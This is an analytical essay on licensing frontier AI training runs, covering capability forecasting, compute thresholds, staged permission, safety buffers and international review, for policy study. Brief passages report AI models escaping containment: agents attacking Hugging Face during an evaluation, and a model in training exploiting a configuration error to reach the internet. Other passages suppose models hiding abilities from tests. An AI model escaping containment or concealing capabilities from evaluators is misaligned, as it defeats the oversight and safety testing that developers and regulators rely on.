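*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to regulate development as well as release: unexpected capabilities can arise, developers can't reliably stop people misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Its two dozen authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not necessarily endorse every claim.

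The paper suggests that governments could require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. It leaves open which agency would decide. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. An inspector could check the first two without knowing what the next model will do. The paper compares this with US rules on dangerous germs and toxins, which require holders to register and accept inspections, although those inspectors know which germs a lab holds and what they do.

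According to the paper, further standards for predicting capabilities still need to be developed. Under these, the company would experiment on small versions of the model before a training run to predict the full model's capabilities. If the results were worrying, it could test checkpoints more often, delay the run until it met certain safety milestones, or not train the model at all.

Another standard would limit a new training run to some multiple of the computing power used for the largest model known to be safe, to prevent large jumps. This requires no forecast of any particular skill, but it assumes that a modest increase in computing power produces a modest increase in danger. Under the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score, with the same illustrative exponent of 0.2, tripling the computing power would raise a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 250. A skill that a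 model acquires or misses depending on its random seed would not follow that formula.

Anderljung and colleagues write in an appendix that no rigorous method exists for determining whether a planned model will have dangerous capabilities. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 94 per cent of whom agreed that leading developers should assess risks before training. This shows support for such assessments, but not that developers can do them well.

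### Forecasts that the applicant must defend

*Certified Safe* depends on prediction more than any of the other proposals. It would cover training runs above 10²⁶ operations and some smaller ones with unusual designs. At a new federal agency, a board of agency officials and independent machine learning experts would decide whether to approve each run before training begins.

The applicant would describe the model's design, its training data and the computing power each stage of training would use. It would also forecast the model's scores at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each. It could support these forecasts with scaling laws, results from earlier models and arguments about its design improvements. One suggested method is to project the model's loss, then estimate its test scores from the relationship Du and colleagues found between the two. According to a footnote,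 this won't necessarily detect future emergent capabilities. It also wouldn't help with tests like the four on which Du and colleagues found a threshold if the company's models had not yet reached that threshold.

If the board could not verify that the applicant's arguments were reasonable, it would probably refuse permission. Otherwise, the forecast would determine how much security and safety testing the company needed during the run. The company would pay for unnecessary precautions if its forecast was too high and risk a forced pause if it was too low.

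During training, the company would test each checkpoint and compare the scores with its forecast. If a score fell outside the forecast range, the company would have to revise its later forecasts, even if it could not explain the discrepancy. The board could stop the run in an extreme case, for example if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was expected to improve much further.

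This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it works only for skills that somebody tests at the checkpoints. Companies would have a reason to give wide ranges, because a forecast of 10 to 90 per cent is almost never wrong. The proposal accepts wide ranges for especially novel models, which are the ones a regulator would understand least. The agency could discourage vagueness by basing the required precautions on the top of the range.

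### From notification to approval

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a regime that national governments would build up over years. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of large training runs, which requires no forecast. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval.

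The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants prepare. It would cover the capabilities the developer expects the model to have, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could review the assessment or carry it out themselves. The training run should not go ahead unless the regulator is assured that the risks are low enough. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof, and uncertainty about the risks would count against approval.

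In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before frontier training continues. It admitted that the new complexity at each level of capability limits how rigorous these cases can be.

Belfield would add a second decision at release, based on independent tests of the finished model. The regulator could then demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training. This second decision would correct a bad forecast from the first stage, unless someone had already stolen the model or done harm with it inside the company.

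### Amodei's two proposals of 2026

Within six months, Amodei went from proposing to regulate the release of models to proposing to regulate their training. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the authorities would block or reverse the release of any that failed. He wrote that Anthropic had until then supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a law written in advance could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real danger.

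In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's CEO offers what he calls an early outline of legislation, with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The principle of pacing the frontier would create a power to block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

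How much approval before training relies on prediction depends on which model the regulator compares with the threshold. If the regulator uses the planned model, someone has to forecast its capabilities. If it uses the company's best existing model, it can test that model and refuse a larger run until the safeguards are adequate. The only prediction this requires is that the next model will be at least as capable as the last, which is usually a safe assumption.

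Anthropic also did not need to forecast a particular skill when it recently postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. According to InfoCom, Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause.

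Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build later ones. This would give evaluators time with the real model before it sped up further research. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

Critics quoted by Common Dreams consider the outline too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. To apply such a ban before training, a regulator would have to predict which training runs would produce an uncontrollable model, or else prohibit every run above some size.

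### Waiting for the finished model

Other proposals apply only once there is a model to test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 that would work this way. Dean Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the US government was already controlling releases informally.

President Trump had signed an executive order that month setting up a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was officially voluntary, but Ball argues that it amounted to compulsory approval. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Ball says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get approval, so every request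 for a general release would be refused. This is a critic's account, and Ball states in the post that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

If Ball is right, officials could measure what the model did but had no agreed standard for deciding whether the result was acceptable. An authority that approved training runs would need both that standard and a forecast of what the model would do.

Waiting until after training has a large advantage, because testers can try the actual model with its post-training and tools. They don't have to rely on uncertain predictions of loss from computing power and of test scores from loss. Ball adds that developers can improve safeguards quickly only by seeing how large numbers of people use a model, which forecasts and laboratory tests can't show.

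A release licence gives no protection before release, when the model already exists and thieves or the company itself can use it. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies often give new models to paid testers first, and that some models may never be meant for release. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra when it first suspected that the model might be Critical.

Once a model is trained, its developer has also spent the money to build it. Ball says that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's enormous cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A regulator that refused permission after training would face much more pressure to change its mind than one that refused before.

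Waiting does not fully remove the need for prediction either, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest repeating a light risk assessment about every three months. If the first assessment was inconclusive, a regulator might wait about a year for signs of danger before classing the model as free of severe risk.

| Scheme | Who decides | When | Main evidence | Reliance on prediction |
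|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | A regulator, not specified | Release, perhaps development | Security, risk assessments, small-scale experiments | Moderate |
| *Certified Safe* | A federal agency and its expert board | Before and during training, then release | Forecast scores, checked at checkpoints | Heavy |
| Belfield | National regulators, with outside assessors | Before training in later stages, then release | Argument that the run is acceptably safe | None at first, heavy later |
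| Amodei, November | Government, with official or licensed testers | Before training, internal use and release | Risk assessments, tests, thresholds | Light or heavy, depending on how thresholds work |
| Amodei, June | An agency like the aviation regulator | Release | Tests and audits | Light |
| US controls, as Hyperdimensional describes them | The administration | Release | Classified testing, no known standard | Light |

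### How much proof, and for how many dangers

Aviation regulators can write exact requirements. *Certified Safe* quotes a rule that a twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. For the Airbus A380, the regulator added 32 special conditions to the usual rules. No such list exists for frontier models. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements could miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety, and suggests that early ones lean towards broad principles. The first applicants would then face the vaguest standard, and regulators would have the least experience of judging forecasts.

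The other proposals are also vague. "Acceptably safe" and "sufficiently dangerous" have no precise meaning without a test and a probability. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an expert regulator could keep an updated list of dangerous capabilities, but they worry that the list would keep growing and overburden developers.

A long list of dangerous capabilities also makes proof much harder. Suppose a regulator lists 50 and wants to be 95 per cent sure that a planned model will have none of them. If the capabilities are independent, the applicant must be about 99.9 per cent sure about each one. To show that its forecasts are that reliable, it would need about 3,000 correct predictions in a row. If five companies each trained two frontier models a year and forecast all 50 capabilities for each model, together they would take six years to make that many predictions. In practice, capabilities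 are related, which makes the requirement for each one less strict but also makes 50 forecasts about one model weaker evidence.

A regulator could ask for less certainty, and for most capabilities it probably should. It would then have to say publicly what chance of a dangerous model it would accept. None of the four proposals for approval before training gives a figure for that chance.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

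Several of these schemes use computing power to decide which training runs to examine. This measure is useful because a company knows before training how much it will use, and the chips and electricity for a very large run are hard to hide. Belfield calls computing power a proxy and explains that governments use it because people often learn of a model's capabilities only after training.

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021 with 280 billion parameters, scored lower on MMLU than a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023. If methods became three times as efficient every year, for example, then after two years a run of about 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that originally took 10²⁶, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it.

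Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by formula as models improve on standard tests, which would bring in more companies and more harmless models each year. They also consider exempting any model expected to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. But the regulator would then need a forecast of what a model with a new algorithm or better data could do, just to decide whom to regulate. A company can also create a loophole by publishing a model just below the threshold, because someone else can continue training it until the total is well above.

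Thresholds based on training compute also miss computing power used outside training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Caputo doubts that this wording captures what makes reasoning models more capable. The European Commission can also classify a model based on its capabilities, which partly addresses the problem for finished models but can't help before a model is trained.

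### What an international reviewer would need

Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would develop common safety standards, monitor whether companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Monitoring could start with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the documents it promised. Later, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work.

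These checks could show how much computing power a company had used, but not how capable the resulting model was. Nuclear inspectors can weigh enriched uranium in kilograms, but hacking skill has no standard unit, so the members of an international review body would all need to measure it the same way.

Unless countries agree on how to test models, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same one. If a model succeeds at an attack 3 per cent of the time, a country that allows it 10 attempts has a 26 per cent chance of seeing a success, while one that allows 100 has a 95 per cent chance. The first country would probably report that the model can't carry out the attack, and the second that it can. Countries would have to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget for each, and how much post-training to do before the test. For biology, they would also have to use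 the same comparison group when measuring uplift.

Governments don't yet agree even on a threshold for computing power. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while the 2023 US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was above the EU threshold but below the US one.

The network of national AI safety institutes could develop common methods. The British and American institutes have agreed to run at least one joint test on a public model. For approval before training, it would be more useful to give several institutes the same application, have each forecast the model's scores separately, and compare the forecasts with the results. An international body that collected such results would see more training runs than any one country, so it could learn sooner which forecasting methods worked.

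To check a forecast properly, the agency's staff would need the developer's small-model results, design and training data. Companies guard this information closely, and governments may not want officials from rival countries to see it. The agency could ask for only the forecast and the final scores, but then it could not tell whether the small models were designed and trained in the same way as the large one. Belfield discusses an alternative in which an organisation certifies each country's regulatory system and leaves individual projects to national authorities. That would keep more of the confidential information within each country, but the organisation would still need to know that approval meant the same thing in each of them.

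China is the hardest case, because it was not among the network's founding members. Belfield proposes letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to accept inspection. According to InfoCom, Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end remote access from China to data centres. If the US did that regardless of how China regulated its developers, it could no longer offer China the chips in exchange for comparable test results.

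## How each answer changes an approval decision

A licensing authority will have to rule on training runs before researchers settle whether sudden jumps in ability are real. What it can approve depends partly on that dispute and partly on the more practical question of whether anyone can forecast the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because forecasters can predict some sudden jumps and can miss a gradual rise that nobody is measuring.

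### Four cases

| Jumps in ability | Danger point | What an authority could soundly approve |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the metric | Predictable | The whole run, with safeguards that suit the top of the forecast range |
| Produced by the metric | Not predictable | A model a few times larger than the last one tested, with partial-credit tests along the way |
| Real | Predictable | A run that stops well short of the known jump, or one that passes it with safeguards already in place |
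| Real | Not predictable | Only a run whose protections would be adequate for the worst plausible result |

If progress is smooth and the danger point is predictable, one decision is enough. The developer forecasts a range for the continuous score. The authority then converts the top of that range into a success rate on the full task and requires safeguards to match that rate. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score came close to this, though for a harmless skill.

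If progress is smooth but nobody knows where the danger point lies, the last tested model is still a good guide to a slightly larger one. Suppose it completes an attack 3 per cent of the time, and success follows the formula that OpenAI used for coding tasks. A model with 4 times the computing power would succeed 7 per cent of the time if the formula's exponent is 0.2, and 13 per cent if it is 0.4. With 100 times the computing power, those figures become 25 and 57 per cent. An authority that doesn't know the exponent can still make a reasonable decision about the smaller increase, but not about the larger one.

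If there is a real jump in ability at a known level of computing power, the authority can approve any run that stays below that level, with a margin for error. By the earlier estimate of the fine-tuning method's error, the ability could appear at about a fifth of the expected computing power, so the authority would have to limit ordinary approval to runs below that lower level.

If jumps in ability are real and unpredictable, tests on the last model are little help in predicting what the next one can do, even when the step between them is small. The authority can then judge only what would happen if a jump occurred. It could approve a training run if even a very capable model would be secure against theft, cut off from the internet and closely monitored.

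A single training run can fall into several of these cases at once. A model's programming ability may follow a well-measured trend while nobody has measured how much its smaller versions help people grow a virus. Because a licence covers the whole model, the least predictable dangerous skill limits what the authority can approve.

### Why smooth progress does not make trends safe

Even if the jumps are artifacts of scoring, an authority cannot assume that it can safely approve runs by extending trends. Anthropic once relied on a mild version of this assumption. Its 2023 safety policy called for a margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power, between the ability that its tests would flag and the ability it considered dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin and that it relied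 on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

That may have been a fair judgement about the models of 2024. As a general rule, the argument holds only if the hazard itself can be measured on a continuous scale. For hacking, the number of completed steps is a reasonable measure. In biology, the nearest equivalent is usually a written test, but models that scored very well on these tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

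An authority also needs to know how scores on individual steps translate into completed attacks. Two models with the same average score per step can complete very different shares of attacks if one model's scores vary much more between targets. An authority could therefore approve a model based on a perfectly accurate forecast of its average score and still misjudge the danger.

Finally, the developer must keep using much the same training recipe. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have failed even if every skill depended smoothly on loss. If any of these conditions isn't met, the authority should approve a short step rather than a full run.

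### Why real jumps do not rule out every run

Regulators can approve a training run even if dangerous skills can appear without warning, provided the developer tests the model soon after such a skill appears and keeps it contained until then. A new skill does no harm until someone uses it, a thief takes the model, or the model acts on its own, so containment and prompt testing let the developer pause the run before a disaster. Refusing every run would make sense if approval were a single, irreversible decision about an unprotected model.

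A developer can also learn from smaller runs before it starts a large one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold in August 2026. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI could justify waiting without knowing which skills the large run would produce.

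The other way to approve a run despite unpredictable jumps is to have safeguards for the worst plausible outcome in place from the start. The authority would have to specify that outcome, for example a model that can break into well-defended networks unaided. It could then check whether the safeguards would be adequate for such a model without forecasting whether training will produce one.

However, a model that suddenly becomes good at hacking may be able to escape containment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that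 developers should not rely on isolated software environments alone. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access.

The argument for refusing a training run is stronger for hacking than for biology, because in biology a model can do little until a person follows its advice. The authority should refuse a run if the developer could not contain a model with the worst plausible level of hacking ability and cannot show that the model would stay below that level.

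### Weighing the chance of a missed danger

Suppose the benefit of a training run is 1, in any unit, and the harm from missing a dangerous capability is 200. On average, the run is worth approving only if the chance of a miss is below 0.5 per cent. If the planned model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous and nobody tests it, the expected harm is 4, and the authority should refuse. If tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models in time to prevent the harm, the chance of a miss falls to 0.2 per cent and the expected harm to 0.4, so the run is worth approving.

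At a 2 per cent risk, the tests would be good enough if they caught just over 75 per cent of dangerous models. The table gives the break-even detection rate for other levels of risk.

| Chance that the planned model is dangerous | Share of dangerous models that tests must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | None |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 97.5% |

The dispute over emergence affects the first column. A developer with a tested forecast might be able to defend an estimate of 2 per cent. If skills jump unpredictably, honest estimates could range from 1 to 20 per cent. Tests that catch 90 per cent of dangerous models would then be good enough for only part of that range.

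The detection rate is uncertain too. Suppose the authority thinks the tests are equally likely to catch 90 per cent of dangerous models or only 50 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, the chance of a miss is 0.6 per cent, and the authority should refuse. It could approve only if it put the chance of having the poorer tests below 37.5 per cent. If the poorer tests caught nothing, perhaps because the model recognised them and hid its ability, a 17 per cent chance of having them would be enough for the authority to refuse.

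Developers could measure the detection rate by training some models to have a harmless skill that resembles the dangerous one, then counting how many the tests flag. If the tests flagged 18 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 68 to 99 per cent. An authority that used the 90 per cent estimate would approve the run. An authority that required the run to be acceptable even at the low end of the interval would refuse it, because a detection rate of 68 per cent would put the chance of a miss at 0.63 per cent. If the tests flagged 36 out of 40, the interval would start at 76 per cent and both authorities would approve.

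A second round of tests would help most if it used different methods from the first. If it caught 90 per cent of the dangerous models that the first round missed, the chance of a miss would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent. But if half of those models had abilities that neither round could reveal, and the second round caught 90 per cent of the rest, the chance would fall only to 0.11 per cent.

Safeguards can sometimes justify approving a run whose results nobody can predict, because they reduce the harm from a missed capability. If good security and monitoring cut that harm from 200 to 20, the run with a 2 per cent risk would have an expected harm of 0.4 and would be worth approving even without tests.

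The figure of 200 is illustrative. If the harm were 1,000, the limit would be 0.1 per cent and tests that caught 90 per cent would no longer be enough. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that companies set the threshold for one of their highest danger levels at a yearly risk between 0.01 and 0.00000001 per cent, before counting safeguards. This range is less strict relative to the 0.5 per cent limit than it looks, because it measures the risk of harm directly and a missed capability doesn't always lead to harm. If 1 in 50 missed capabilities led to such harm within a year, a 0.5 per cent chance of a miss would mean a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent.

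### Permission in stages

Under staged permission, the authority licenses part of a run, and the developer must test a checkpoint before it can continue. The rules have to specify in advance what happens after a bad result. Anthropic (2023) did this in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous they were. If a checkpoint triggered a warning, training could continue only with the protections for the next level in place. If they weren't ready, the company would pause and investigate:

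- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, the company would write a better test before continuing.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were ready.
- If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down access to it and decide whether to delete it.

An authority could adopt much the same rules and have its own staff decide which description applied. It would also need a way to stop a run quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that can stop further model output from its research work within 35 seconds of an order.

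Tests of a checkpoint can understate what the finished model will be able to do. As Anthropic pointed out in 2023, an unfinished model hasn't had all of its post-training, and its performance may not rise in step with the computing power used so far. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can also fail a test of a skill it has. Developers can correct for this by giving a copy of the checkpoint some quick post-training before testing it, and allowing a margin for what is still missing. Anthropic later found that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. An authority should therefore check how hard the developer tried to draw out each skill before it accepts a low score.

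Stages also lengthen training. Three two-week stops would make a four-month run about a third longer. OpenAI says its new security standards have brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. A developer can avoid part of the delay by testing a copy of the checkpoint while training continues, provided the model is still far enough from the danger point.

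A legal deadline would stop the authority from adding unnecessary delay. *Certified Safe* describes how a 1938 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and how amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days. A training run that lasts a few months would need much shorter deadlines for each stage. The law should also keep the run paused if the authority misses a deadline. Otherwise, an understaffed authority would approve dangerous runs by default.

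### A limit on each step

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from post-training and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss, so it could miss skills that barely affect the loss.

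The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model scores just below the warning level, it will have four times the effective compute by the next test, which is two-thirds of the dangerous amount. Its effective compute can then grow by another 50 per cent before it reaches the dangerous amount. If the run had taken 60 days to reach the second test at a steady pace, the company would have about 30 more days to finish testing.

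That calculation holds only if the tests measure everything the model could do. If post-training later added as much ability as a threefold increase in effective compute, the finished model would be at twice the dangerous amount. The margin would have to be 18 times (4 × 3 × 1.5) to cover the fourfold step, the missing post-training and the same time for testing.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. The company kept the fourfold step but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than well. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds.

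The version in force from July 2026 sets no fixed step in computing power. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when one in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or from speeding up AI research. The reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. A licensing law would remove much of this problem within one country, because every developer there would have to pause at the same point.

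A regulator could revive the step limit by refusing to license training beyond four times the effective compute of the developer's last tested model. To train a model 10 times larger, the developer would have to stop for tests 40 per cent of the way through. With a twofold limit, it would stop at 20, 40 and 80 per cent. If skills improve smoothly, shorter steps keep each surprise small. If skills jump, a jump can happen within any step, and shorter steps only help the developer discover it sooner. Earlier discovery is still useful if the model is contained, because the developer would not spend months training and using a dangerous model without knowing it.

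### Safety buffers

A safety buffer means setting safeguards for a level of ability somewhat above the forecast. If a developer expects its model to finish 3 per cent of attacks, the authority might require protections suitable for a model that finishes 20 per cent. One objection is that the size of the buffer is arbitrary. Anthropic's experience supports this objection, because the company chose a factor of six and said a year later that nobody could calculate the right factor.

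An authority could base the buffer on past forecasting errors instead. Suppose it has compared 19 forecasts with their results and sets the buffer to cover the largest underestimate. If the next forecast is made in the same way and is no harder than the others, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its error will exceed the buffer. To reduce that chance to 1 in 200, the authority would need 199 earlier forecasts, a longer record than any regulator has.

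The buffer would still start as a rough judgement, but the authority could correct it as results came in. It should be larger when the developer changes its methods, because past errors are then a weaker guide to future ones. Even an arbitrary buffer is usually better than none, because an unbiased forecast is too low about half the time, and safeguards set exactly at the forecast would then be too weak.

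### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

An authority also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. It could require the developer to treat a danger threshold as reached unless tests rule it out. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. If it had waited until it was sure the model had reached the Critical level, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker protections.

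This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the model, the data and the staff to test it. The usual way to meet such a burden is a safety case, although OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as a goal.

Ruling out a danger is hard, and it gets harder as models improve. To be 95 per cent confident that a model succeeds at an attack less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs to see it fail about 300 times in a row. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore chose to write a report on sabotage risk for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

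If tests can't rule out the danger for any new model, the rule will catch many harmless ones. Suppose 2 in 100 planned models are dangerous, and the tests flag 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About 10 of every 12 alarms will be false. If the authority permanently stopped every flagged model, false alarms would lower the average value of a run from about 0.58 to 0.48 in the example with a harm of 200. Even if the tests flagged half of the harmless models, the average would be 0.09, slightly better than refusing every run.

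The authority can reduce this burden by responding to an alarm with stronger safeguards and further tests, and refusing permission only if those fail. It can also exempt small runs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield argues that oversight should be proportionate to risk so that low-risk runs don't face unnecessary delays. A threshold based on computing power would spare most companies these delays, because only a few can afford frontier runs, and each of those makes only one or two a year. But *Certified Safe* lists the difficulty of filtering out safe models by computing power alone as one of the main problems with its own scheme.

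### A second decision before use or release

A licence to train a model should not include permission to use it. If regulators make a second decision after training, as Belfield proposes, they can base the first mainly on whether the developer could safely hold a very capable model, and the second on tests of what the model can do. A safety case for training would then have to cover only the developer's own research systems, which is a much narrower claim than saying the model is safe for millions of users.

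The second decision should come both before internal use and before release. According to IT之家, OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access it did not have during training, including to more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Anthropic allows itself up to 30 days to publish its analysis after determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Publishing the analysis informs the public but could come too late for a regulator to prevent harm.

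Developers can object that a second decision delays useful products and makes a training licence less valuable, because they might spend heavily on a model they cannot sell. OpenAI acknowledges that its own requirements slow its releases. An authority could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its tests and pass marks before training starts, and by allowing limited use with stronger safeguards if a model fails some of the tests. But it could not promise approval in advance without relying on the forecast that the second decision is meant to check.
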